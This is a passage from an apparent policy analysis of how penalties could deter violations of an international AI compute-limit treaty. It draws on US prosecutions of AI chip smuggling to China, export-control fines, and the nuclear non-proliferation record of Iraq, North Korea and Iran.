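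Evidence of a hidden training run would probably be easier to dispute than evidence of a large nuclear test, which seismographs in many countries record. The evidence for a training run might consist of an unusual electricity bill, a report from an anonymous informant and an intercepted message that an intelligence agency does not want to publish. The accused government could say that the chips were running a climate model, and it might move them before inspectors settled the matter.

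The violation may also threaten some allies more than others. Roberts notes that Middle Eastern members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took little interest in North Korea's violations, while East Asian members took little interest in Iraq's. Governments that believe superintelligence would endanger everyone should find it easier to unite. But a government that sees only a commercial race may be glad to buy a better model from the violator, which could offer discounts to anyone who stayed neutral.

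Roberts is less pessimistic than Iklé about the means of enforcement. Since 1961, governments have set up permanent treaty bodies to deal with violations and have learned to direct sanctions at the companies involved. But these measures still depend on cooperation between the major powers, which would also be the main suspects under a compute treaty.

### Penalties that may come too late

A violator that expects a decisive lead may not care about penalties that arrive after it has gained that lead. Patell and Guest discuss this problem in a different setting, where the United States tries to convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that the usual consequences of breaking a promise may be too mild, because an aggressive state could pretend to be restrained until it had the advantage. A sum that looks enormous today might seem trivial to a government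 that expects AI to make its economy many times larger.

The same reasoning applies to a government that promises not to exceed a compute limit. Its own voters may not punish it for breaking a promise to a foreign rival if the country seems to benefit. Other governments normally hold it to its word because they will have to deal with it again, but after a breakout they might have little bargaining power left. Finke expects reputation to be the main reason for great powers to comply if they cannot switch off one another's chips. Finke also says that reputation matters most if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states that lack it, but nobody knows whether they would.

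Economic penalties can still deter a government, because it is rarely certain that its secret model will be decisive. If the model turns out to be merely good, the government will have to keep trading with everyone else. The penalties work better against companies and smaller states, which cannot expect to dominate the countries that punish them.

### Automatic penalties

The parties could agree on a penalty in advance and have it take effect without a further decision. One government with a veto can normally prevent punishment, but if the penalty applies unless the governments agree to stop it, a veto keeps it in place. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used this mechanism, and UN sanctions on Iran returned under it in 2025.

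Building penalties into AI chips could make them more direct. The notes to the draft treaty describe a licensing system in which new AI chips would stop working unless several parties kept approving them. A party could then punish a violator by not renewing its approval. The notes also mention mutual kill switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters. Licensing seems preferable because a falsely accused party could restart its chips after clearing its name. Either system would require secure hardware that manufacturers have not yet developed.

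Automatic penalties deter better but punish more innocent states. In an invented example, a monthly test detects 60% of violations and wrongly accuses 5% of compliant states. A violator gains 10 by cheating, and the full penalty is 30. In the first of three designs, governments review each alarm and punish half of the guilty states flagged and a tenth of the innocent ones. In the second, every alarm triggers the full penalty. In the third, an alarm automatically halts the suspicious work, which takes 2 from the accused state and deprives a real violator of its gain. Governments then decide whether to impose the remaining 28, and they punish at the same rates as in the first design.

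| Design | Average result of cheating | Average result of complying | Advantage of complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments decide everything | −2 | −0.15 | 1.85 |
| Full penalty is automatic | −14 | −1.5 | 12.5 |
| Automatic halt, governments decide the rest | −5.6 | −0.24 | 5.36 |

The fully automatic design deters cheating best by far. But with 12 tests a year, an honest state has a 46% chance of at least one false accusation and loses 18 a year on average. If membership is worth 10 a year to the state, it will leave. Under the mixed design, it loses about 2.9 a year, so it stays, and cheating is still clearly worse than complying. This suggests making the first response automatic but mild, and delaying severe penalties until inspectors have checked.

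However, licences and kill switches work only on chips that the parties know about, so they could stop a forbidden run at a declared site but not one in a hidden cluster of older hardware. If the run were hidden, the violator would lose the use of its commercial chips, which might be a heavy penalty, but the run would continue.

A state might also worry that its rival would let licences lapse during an unrelated dispute over trade or Taiwan. Finke warns that violations are more likely if an agreement leaves its members too little sovereignty. The draft treaty's exit terms could add to that problem. A party that withdraws must give 12 months' notice, rather than the four months Finke recommends, and remove or permanently disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. It remains subject to protective actions afterwards. These terms stop a state from using withdrawal as an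 easy route to a breakout, but a state that feels unfairly punished would lose so much by leaving that it might prefer to stay and cheat, and other states might decide never to join.

Kill switches are also dangerous because a violator can use them. A state with a hidden cluster could begin its breakout by shutting off its rival's declared chips. The rival would presumably shut off the violator's declared chips in return, making the hidden cluster far more valuable. Licences that took several weeks to lapse would give the rival time to respond, but they would also give an ordinary violator that long to finish its training run.

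## Chip smuggling under US export controls

The US effort to keep advanced AI chips out of China is the closest existing test of these ideas, but it is imperfect because China never consented to the controls. Epoch AI notes that selling a restricted chip inside China is not illegal there. Chinese buyers therefore have little to fear from their own government, and American courts can rarely reach them. US prosecutors have mostly charged traders and vendors, whereas a treaty would also have to deter governments.

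### How many chips reached China

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the median, smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's. The estimate covers only hardware that physically entered China, so it leaves out chips that Chinese companies rented abroad.

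Epoch estimated the total in two ways. The first starts from chips that left legitimate supply chains. Epoch listed the cases alleged in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered that figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and raised it to account for undiscovered smuggling, which gave a median estimate of about 530,000.

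The second estimate is based on reporters' counts of sellers inside China and what those sellers said about their sales. Epoch assumed that between 38 and 150 vendors each handled between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year in 2024, and added an allowance for chips that bypass the vendors. The median is about 700,000. Epoch then combined the two estimates, which produced a narrower range than either alone. The narrower range is reasonable if the two estimates' errors are independent, but both use some of the same reported deals.

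Two cases account for 89% of the alleged total. One is the Super Micro prosecution described below. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. According to press reports, it imported about 50,000 more Nvidia chips than Nvidia could find at Megaspeed's sites. If that gap has an innocent explanation and only half of the Super Micro servers reached China, the documented total falls to about 100,000.

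Epoch's largest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that is ever detected. Epoch uses a median of about 25% and a range of 10% to 80%, although a footnote gives the upper bound as 60%. The median is partly based on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), since nobody has measured the rate for chips. This share includes smuggling that investigators discover long after the chips have arrived, so the chance of stopping a shipment before it arrives must be lower.

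Customs records provide some independent evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Customs figures can disagree for reasons other than smuggling, but a gap this large is consistent with smuggling on the scale the indictments allege.

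### What prosecutors have proved and what they allege

The clearest conviction comes from Operation Gatekeeper. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. They and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips in about eight months. Epoch AI reports, based on the plea agreement, that 1,776 chips are believed to have reached China. The authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash in the wider investigation. They also charged two other men, who had not been convicted when the department announced the case in December 2025.

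In the largest case, which is still only an allegation, prosecutors in March 2026 charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker with conspiring to divert its servers to China. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes purchases of about $2.5 billion by a company in Southeast Asia, which allegedly posed as the final user. The indictment alleges that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China over a few weeks in spring 2025, so the total that reached China may be considerably smaller than $2.5 billion. The co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, pleaded not guilty, and the manager was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

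Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro itself, but its shares fell about 12% in after-hours trading on the news, according to Fortune (2026). A smuggling case can therefore sharply reduce a company's market value without any court imposing a penalty, although all shareholders bear the loss, including those who did not know about the smuggling.

The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) announced another arrest in October. Prosecutors accuse Greg Lui, the owner of a small technology company, of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* dates the alleged shipments to 2023 and 2024, so the arrest came at least 21 months after the last of them.

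A delay of that length matters because buyers can use the chips for a large training run in the meantime. In one order, Lui allegedly paid $7.6 million for 27 servers containing H100s. At the same price per server, and with the usual eight chips in each, $300 million would buy about 8,500 H100s. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, those chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 11 months. If the allegations are true, the buyers may have got most of the use they wanted from the chips before anyone was arrested. Prosecuting the seller could still deter other sellers.

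| Case | Value | Latest reported status | Longest possible prison term on one count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and Hao Global | At least $160 million, including attempted exports | Guilty pleas, October 2025 | 10 years for Hsu |
| Super Micro co-founder and two others | $2.5 billion in purchases, at least $510 million allegedly diverted | Charged, March 2026 | 20 years |
| Greg Lui | More than $300 million | Charged, October 2026 | 20 years |

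Actual sentences can be far shorter than these maximums. On 12 June 2026, a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips to China illegally (Clough 2026). If the charge was conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act, the law behind most of the controls, the sentence was about 5% of the 20-year maximum. A broker who read about this case would have little reason to expect 20 years, but the case doesn't show what the organiser of a billion-dollar scheme would get, because judges take account of the size of an offence, the defendant's role and any cooperation.

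### Fines and the agency that imposes them

BIS can also impose fines without a criminal trial. David Peters, the official in charge of export enforcement, told a congressional hearing on 24 February 2026 that the maximum fine was twice the value of the unlawful transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. He said this was not enough to deter violators or make companies take compliance seriously (Peters 2026, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*).

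Pressed by a committee member, Peters suggested that fines could start at four times the transaction's value or go "dramatically higher", according to Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push*. A bill to raise the multiple from two to four already existed. It would also raise the alternative maximum to $1.2 million, according to the Office of Rep. Keith Self's *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement of U.S. Export Control* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 44–0 in April 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (2025).

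BIS has been collecting larger fines under existing law. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, testified in *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026) that its monetary penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. He said that too many businesses had previously treated export controls as a cost of doing business. In the two largest cases that he and Peters cited, Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million over chipmaking equipment, and Cadence paid $95 million over chip-design software. Neither case involved smuggled AI chips. Both companies are large and have American assets that BIS can reach, unlike a broker who operates through a shell company in a third country.

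The agency has modest resources for the task. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said at the February hearing that BIS had only 11 export control officers overseas to check how buyers use controlled goods (Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, *RM Kamlager-Dove Delivers Opening Remarks at Foreign Affairs South & Central Asia*, 2026). According to a draft amendment published by the House Rules Committee, officers carried out over 1,400 checks in 60 countries in fiscal 2024. That is about 127 checks per officer, or one every two working days, and the checks cover all controlled goods, from machine tools to aircraft parts. That year, BIS also processed over 45,000 licence applications worth more than $500 billion.

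By July, Kessler counted 25 enforcement officials overseas, though that figure may include other kinds of staff, and was asking Congress to fund an increase to 65. He also wanted to expand the enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669.

Mangalorean reported from the February hearing that BIS had collected about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution in fiscal 2025, against funding of about $191 million. Peters's written testimony gives the same $278 million but puts the enforcement arm's funding at $87 million, so the $191 million is apparently the whole agency's budget. Collections were therefore about 1.5 times the larger budget and 3.2 times the smaller one. Neither ratio measures deterrence, because BIS would collect nothing if controls deterred everyone.

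The agency has failed to detect some large violations. Representative Bill Huizenga, who chaired the hearing, said Huawei had obtained enough components from TSMC in 2024 to make the equivalent of 1.5 million of its best AI chips. He said the US government learned of this only because a technology blog discovered it (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks*, 2026). TSMC had not been penalized when he spoke.

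Trade policy can also make punishment less likely after detection. At a hearing in July, Huizenga questioned Kessler about BIS guidance that appeared to let Chinese companies keep chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation obtained through smuggling or other loopholes. Legis1 (2026) also reports that the government had gone eight months without adding companies to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign firms. Members of both parties took this as a sign that enforcement had given way to trade diplomacy with Beijing.

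### What brokers earn and what would deter them

Epoch AI's list of cases includes the purchase and resale prices of two large deals that journalists uncovered. One broker obtained about 4,800 chips worth $180 million and resold them for $230 million, a markup of 28%. Another sold about 2,000 chips worth $50 million for $103 million, a markup of 106%. Brokers also pay for transport, intermediaries and perhaps bribes, so their profits were presumably lower than these markups.

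These prices make it possible to apply the deterrence condition to a fine. Let M be the markup as a fraction of the purchase price, and k the fine as a multiple of that price. If a broker who is caught loses the profit and pays the fine, smuggling is unprofitable on average when the chance of punishment exceeds

M / (M + k)

| Reported deal | Markup | Chance of punishment needed with a fine of twice the value | With a fine of four times the value |
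|---|---|---|---|
| Bought for $180 million, sold for $230 million | 28% | 12% | 6% |
| Bought for $50 million, sold for $103 million | 106% | 35% | 21% |

If the authorities detected 25% of smuggling, as in Epoch's median assumption, and always punished it, the existing maximum fine would deter the first broker but not the second. Raising the maximum to four times the value would deter both. If the authorities punished only half of the smuggling they detected, the chance of punishment would be 12.5%, and even the larger fine would not deter the second broker. If BIS based the fine on the resale price, a 20% chance of punishment would be enough for the existing maximum to deter the second broker.

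These figures assume that brokers can pay the fines. A trader who has made $50 million is unlikely to have $360 million, the fine at twice the value of the first deal, let alone $720 million, the fine at four times. If the authorities could recover only the $50 million profit and another $20 million of the trader's own money, deterrence would require a 71% chance of punishment under either legal maximum. Brokers may also have little of their own money at risk in the goods. In the Hao Global case, more than $50 million of the funding came by wire transfer from China.

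For such people, deterrence has to come mostly from prison. A trader who expects a $50 million profit and a 25% chance of punishment would be deterred only if the whole penalty, on top of losing the profit, seemed at least as bad as losing $150 million. Twenty years in prison might well seem that bad, but a year and a day probably wouldn't. However, the profit from a large scheme may be split among several people who each risk prison, so each has less to gain.

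A broker's chance of getting caught also grows with each shipment. If each shipment independently had a 5% chance of exposing the scheme, ten shipments would together have a 40% chance of exposing it. Investigators who catch a repeat smuggler can often trace the earlier shipments, which is one reason Epoch assumes a higher detection rate for chip smuggling than for some other illicit trades. A broker who makes one large deal and then stops faces much less risk.

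Larger fines may be more useful against established manufacturers and distributors, which can pay them and investigate their own customers. But Peters warned that raising fines could discourage companies from reporting their own violations. If doubling the fine halved the share of violations that regulators learned about, the average fine per violation would stay the same.

Suppliers can also reduce a smuggler's profit without court action. Nvidia says it provides no support or repairs for restricted products (Maruccia, 2025, *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*). Buyers should therefore be willing to pay less for a smuggled chip than for a legal one with a warranty. The two markups suggest that this discount has not been enough to make the trade unprofitable.

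### New rules in Taiwan and the United States

Taiwan is bringing its export rules closer to America's. It plans to add AI servers and the latest chips to its list of controlled exports, and smugglers would face up to five years in prison, a fine of about $92,500, or both, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. The fine is about a third of what Lui allegedly paid for a single server, so it adds almost no deterrence beyond prison. The more important change is probably that Taiwanese prosecutors will have a clearer offence to charge. Many AI servers pass through Taiwan, and local prosecutors can arrest people whom American ones cannot easily reach. Taiwanese prosecutors had already indicted nine people in September over exports of Nvidia's B300 chips to China, as Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up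 to 20 years in prison* reports.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s November 2026 rule on renting compute, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, also requires licences to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of an unacceptable risk that they will be diverted. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The licences give BIS a chance to question a suspicious order before the chips leave. In the Lui case, the alleged route ran through Malaysia and Singapore, when chips could still be sent there without a licence.

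The rule also allows the Commerce Department to restrict US imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or to make it harder for those countries to obtain chips. Unlike a fine on a broker, these penalties give a government a reason to police its own traders. Shortly before the rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. These disclosures would make it easier to notice a company buying more chips than it could run. However, the United States may find it hard to penalise a country that hosts many American data centres.

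National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) observes that, before BIS's interim final rule on remote GPU access, companies had little reason to smuggle chips into China if they could apparently rent Chinese customers the same computing power from a neighbouring country. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited such rentals, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) calls the agency's assertions about earlier rentals contestable. A penalty for past rentals could not have deterred anyone who reasonably thought the rentals were legal, but BIS's claim may make operators more cautious from now on.

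Operators do not need a licence to provide computing power for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what to show users of shops and social networks. This exemption could be difficult to police, because an operator might falsely describe another training run as work on a recommender system. BIS would then have to deal with misuse of declared chips, with fewer inspection rights than a treaty would provide.

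Restricting rentals may also increase smuggling. A Chinese company that can no longer rent 10,000 advanced chips in Malaysia may be willing to pay more to have them smuggled, and a higher price gives brokers more reason to take the risk. The new licences tend to reduce smuggling by making the chips harder to obtain. It is too early to tell which effect is larger.

### Penalties, detection or demand?

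Smuggling on the scale that Epoch estimates could result from weak penalties, from adequate penalties but rare detection, or from Chinese buyers paying so much that neither penalties nor detection made much difference. In the deterrence condition, a fine of $360 million with a 10% chance of punishment has the same average cost as a fine of $180 million with a 20% chance, so the amount of smuggling cannot distinguish between them.

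The growth of chip smuggling doesn't show whether penalties deter it. Epoch's median estimate of smuggled compute tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, while BIS imposed about twenty times as much in penalties. But most of the penalty money came from cases unrelated to AI chips, and demand was also changing. In April 2025 the United States began to require licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and smugglers reportedly brought over $1 billion worth of AI chips into China in the following three months. Demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall when the United States lifted the restriction in July. The legal maximum fine stayed at the same multiple of the transaction's value throughout, so this episode is fairly good evidence that smuggling responds to potential profit, but it isn't evidence of how smuggling would respond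 to a heavier penalty.

Prices in China could help separate the effects of demand from those of enforcement, because each affects prices differently. The table assumes that only one factor changes at a time and that brokers compete.

| Change | Broker's markup | Chips smuggled |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese demand rises | Up | Up |
| Enforcement weakens | Down | Up |
| Enforcement becomes stricter | Up | Down |

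If markups had risen between 2024 and 2025 as smuggling grew, rising demand would be the more likely explanation. Two reported deals are too few to establish a trend, especially since markups vary with chip type and order size. Even good price data would not separate the effect of penalties from that of detection, because a broker who adds the average cost of punishment to the price does so whether that cost comes from a large fine or frequent arrests.

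If Congress raised the maximum fine to four times the transaction's value without hiring more investigators, a fall in smuggling would be some evidence that the old fine was too low. But Congress is also considering a larger enforcement budget, and the November rule has already changed both the supply of chips and the demand for them, so the effect of a higher fine would be hard to isolate.

The officials who call for heavier penalties also have a stake in the answer. Peters and Kessler know more about the cases than outsiders do, but they were asking Congress for more powers and money when they described the existing ones as inadequate. Nvidia, which wants looser controls, takes the opposite view. After Lui's arrest, it called smuggling "a losing proposition" and pointed to the prosecutions its cooperation had made possible. That may turn out to be right for the smugglers who were caught,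 but Nvidia's statement leaves out those who were not.

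## Whether weak penalties encouraged nuclear cheating

States that secretly pursued nuclear weapons after promising not to are closer than chip smugglers to the violators a compute treaty would have to deter. Smugglers break a rule that their customers' government never accepted. Most of these states made their promise in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. The treaty recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear powers. Every other member agrees to do without nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA inspect its nuclear material.

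Kaplow (2014), in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*, counts 16 other states that have had active weapons programmes since 1968. Nine belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty during at least part of their programme. Only one of the nine, North Korea, acquired a bomb, and it announced its withdrawal before testing one. That is a good record for a treaty with about 190 members, but it does not show whether penalties contributed to it.

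### What a fair test has to include

A government considering cheating can weigh only the penalty it expects, which may be much heavier or lighter than the one others later impose. A fair test of whether weak penalties encouraged cheating therefore has to estimate the penalty the government expected from what it knew at the time, such as how others had treated earlier violators and how much the country depended on whoever might punish it.

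The test also has to include the states that a threat deterred, which leave no case to study. In a hypothetical example, 20 states want the bomb, and 16 of them depend on a country that threatens to cut off aid to any state that tries to get it. Those 16 never start. The other four do, and sanctions stop one of them. A historian who studied only the sanctions would find that they failed three times out of four, although the threat and the sanctions together stopped 17 of the 20 states. This kind of bias, called a selection effect, appears to be large in the nuclear record.

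The known cases also leave out countries that cheated without being caught, which makes inspections look more effective than they were. South Korea's secret experiments, some of which dated from the early 1980s, became known in 2004 because South Korea reported them.

### The states that never started

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, tried to account for a selection effect: looking only at sanctions that were imposed misses the states that the threat of sanctions deterred. In the late 1970s the US Congress passed laws that made sanctions against states seeking the bomb a credible threat, and the United States began to use them regularly. Miller analysed a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of US sanctions episodes, and the South Korean and Taiwanese weapons programmes. He concludes that sanctions since the late 1970s have failed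 to halt programmes already under way, but the threat of them has deterred states from starting one, mainly states that depend on the United States for their economy or their security.

The key decision in this account is whether to start a programme, and a state may make it many years before anyone exposes the programme. By the time a violation is public, the states that feared sanctions most have already been deterred.

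Miller's later book, *Stopping the Bomb*, finds that sanctions stopped a programme already under way in only three of 22 cases (14%), as Matthew Fuhrmann reports in *Roundtable XI-9*, a discussion of the book (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019). Fuhrmann explains that states which go ahead despite a known threat have usually decided that the bomb is worth being sanctioned for. Sanctions can still change their minds if they come as a surprise. South Korea and Taiwan began their programmes before the American laws existed, so they may not have expected sanctions. Iraq and Iran may have expected American sanctions but not the much broader international ones that followed.

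The timing of new weapons programmes fits Miller's argument. Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller* says that nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have since. Kaplow's dates show a smaller drop, from nine new programmes in the 1970s to four in the 1980s, none in the 1990s and one in the 2000s. The five countries that started programmes after the 1970s were Iran, North Korea, Romania, Yugoslavia and Syria. None was an American ally, as Miller would predict.

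Other things changed in the same years. Julia Macdonald, another participant in the discussion, points out that the main exporters of nuclear technology formed a group to restrict sales in the mid-1970s. Fuhrmann adds that the NPT, which came into force in 1970, may have made sanctions easier to justify, although Miller's results hold after accounting for which states had ratified it. Andrew Coe thinks the book neglects the Soviet Union, which was also restraining its friends.

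The American threat was also less consistent than the laws suggest. Jayita Sarkar notes that after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States overlooked Pakistan's weapons programme and gave the country military aid because it wanted Pakistan's help. Pakistan had never joined the NPT, so its programme did not violate the treaty, but other governments could see that a strategically located ally might escape punishment.

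Miller's work is still the best evidence that a heavy expected penalty prevents nuclear cheating, but it provides less evidence about states that do not depend on the country making the threat. Miller (2014), the doctoral thesis behind the article, found that recent nuclear aspirants all came from outside the American sphere of influence.

### Inspections and the example of others

Kaplow also tested whether the strength of inspections and the recent behaviour of other members affected which NPT members had weapons programmes between 1968 and 2010. If the number of violators had risen by one over the previous three years, the odds that a given member had a weapons programme roughly doubled. The likely reason is that, as in a stag hunt, a state is less willing to do without a weapon when its neighbours may be building one.

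Members were also less likely to pursue weapons when a larger share of them had accepted full inspections. That share grew slowly. In 1995 only 55% of members had any comprehensive inspection agreement in force, although the treaty requires one within 18 months of joining. By 2010, 87% did.

Both results need some caution. As Kaplow describes it, the count of violators seems to include the state whose behaviour it is supposed to predict, which alone would produce some correlation. Inspection strength is an average for the whole treaty, so anything else that improved over the same decades, including the American threat of sanctions, could explain part of the result. Kaplow also found that members with a defence pact with a nuclear power were more likely to seek weapons. This is some evidence against Miller's argument, but the measure also includes allies of the Soviet Union and China, and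 it covers years before the American laws.

If violations encourage imitation, an enforcer may prefer to keep them secret. *Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, an article on nuclear proliferation, examines when the United States publicises violations it detects. A secret violation cannot lead to open sanctions, so the published record probably understates both how often states cheated and how often private warnings stopped them.

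### Iraq before 1991

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and let inspectors check its declared nuclear material. Saddam Hussein wanted to dominate the Gulf and match Israel, which already had the bomb. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor Iraq had bought from France. Iraq then built up a secret programme to enrich uranium.

Iraq had little reason to fear the treaty's other members. During the Iran-Iraq War, the UN Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons but imposed no sanctions for it, and Sarkar notes that the United States had ignored Osirak's potential for making weapons. Another Israeli air strike was a more realistic danger, but only to sites Israel could find.

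The inspectors mostly visited the facilities Iraq had declared. They checked reactor fuel at the Tuwaitha research centre while Iraq developed uranium enrichment in other buildings there. Foreign intelligence agencies also missed most of Iraq's nuclear sites. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, coalition planners had two on their target list, and inspectors later found more than 20.

After Iraq's defeat, Security Council Resolution 687 ordered it to give up everything that could contribute to a nuclear weapon and gave inspectors far wider access. Iraq at first hid its enrichment equipment. It admitted to the programme in July 1991, after inspectors photographed trucks carrying some of the equipment out of a military site. Iraq's nuclear programme ended, but the sanctions continued until the American invasion of 2003.

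Poor detection explains Iraq's cheating better than a weak penalty does. The eventual punishment was about as severe as any treaty could threaten, but it followed the invasion of Kuwait, and Iraq could hardly have expected it for enriching uranium. The IAEA also saw detection as the problem, and in 1997 it introduced the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that lets inspectors look for undeclared activity as well as count declared material.

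### North Korea from 1992 to its first test

North Korea's government feared for its survival after the Cold War, when it lost most of its Soviet support and still faced American troops across the border. It had joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let its inspection agreement take effect until 1992. The Security Council had never punished a state simply for breaking the treaty, and China, the North's main protector, had a veto.

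Detection was quick in North Korea's case. The country declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in one operation. Within months, chemical analysis suggested that it had separated plutonium several times and might have more than it had declared. When the IAEA asked in February 1993 to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

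The UN Security Council's Resolution 825 asked North Korea to reconsider withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty but contained no sanctions. The United States threatened to seek sanctions, but then negotiated the Agreed Framework of 1994. According to *Getting the Balance Right* (Millar, Lopez et al., 2021), North Korea stopped producing plutonium and readmitted inspectors in exchange for fuel oil, two new reactors and the beginnings of diplomatic recognition. It kept its plutonium promise for eight years but secretly pursued uranium enrichment. The United States also fell behind on delivering the oil and the reactors.

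North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, after the United States confronted it about uranium enrichment, and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty a month later. The IAEA referred the matter to the Security Council in February 2003, but the Council did nothing for more than three years. It imposed broad sanctions in Resolution 1718, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006. Millar and colleagues count 20 further resolutions by 2021, none of which persuaded North Korea to give up its weapons. They attribute much of this failure to lax enforcement by China, which accounted for more than 80% of North Korea's foreign trade.

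A weak penalty contributed more in North Korea than in Iraq, because the other parties knew about the violation for 14 years before the UN imposed sanctions for it. But a government that believed the bomb would keep it in power might have accepted even a very heavy penalty. A serious threat of force would have risked a war in which North Korean artillery could have devastated Seoul. So q, the chance that punishment follows detection, was low for reasons that no treaty could have removed.

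Rewards might also have affected the incentive to cheat. Coe argues that inducements work under the same conditions as sanctions, if they are credible and generous enough. A violator loses more when it values the agreement, just as it does when the penalty is heavier. By this standard, the Agreed Framework deterred cheating poorly, because delays in delivering the benefits left North Korea with less to lose.

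### Iran from 2002 to the American withdrawal

Iran began its secret enrichment work in the mid-1980s, during its war with Iraq, which was attacking it with chemical weapons. Iran may have concluded from the Security Council's mild reaction to those attacks that it could not count on other countries to protect it or to punish violators. It had also stopped depending on the United States after its 1979 revolution, and was already under US sanctions for other reasons.

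In August 2002, an exiled opposition group revealed two undeclared nuclear sites in Iran. The IAEA concluded the following year that Iran had concealed nuclear activities for about 18 years. Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment. US intelligence agencies later judged that it had also stopped designing weapons in autumn 2003, mainly because of the scrutiny and pressure that followed its exposure. This suggests that detection had some effect before the UN imposed any sanctions.

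Iran resumed enrichment in 2006. The Security Council demanded a halt in Resolution 1696 that July and imposed its first sanctions in Resolution 1737 in December, more than four years after the exposure. Later American and European restrictions on Iran's oil and banks hurt Iran much more.

The sanctions led to a deal in 2015, endorsed in Resolution 2231. American negotiators wanted to lengthen Iran's "breakout time", the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to at least a year. Iran accepted a limit of 3.67% on enrichment, cut its stockpile of enriched uranium by 98% and shut down two thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The deal also included intrusive inspections to catch violations early. With a breakout time of a year, if inspectors noticed a violation within a month, other governments would have about 11 months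 to respond.

The United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran complied. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits a year later. In 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60%, close to the 90% normally used in weapons, and stopped applying the Additional Protocol. In 2024 the US secretary of state estimated that Iran could produce enough fissile material for a weapon in one or two weeks.

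Before 2002, Iran's main advantage was that inspectors were not looking for undeclared sites. After 2018, Iran exceeded the limits openly, although it already faced severe American sanctions. It had been under those sanctions even while it complied, so exceeding the limits brought little extra punishment and gave it something to bargain with.

### Iran under restored sanctions and attack

The 2015 deal included an automatic penalty that a veto could not block. Any participant could complain of significant non-performance, and the UN's earlier sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned at the end of September.

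The mechanism overcame the veto but could not make every government enforce the result. Russia and China rejected the restoration as invalid, but the IAEA accepted it, and the agency's director general again reports on Iran to the Council as well as to the agency's Board. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) is one such report.

By then Iran had suffered a much harsher penalty. Israel attacked its nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, and the United States joined later that month. Both attacked nuclear sites again in the war that began on 28 February 2026. In October, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في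 غياب المفتشين* (2026).

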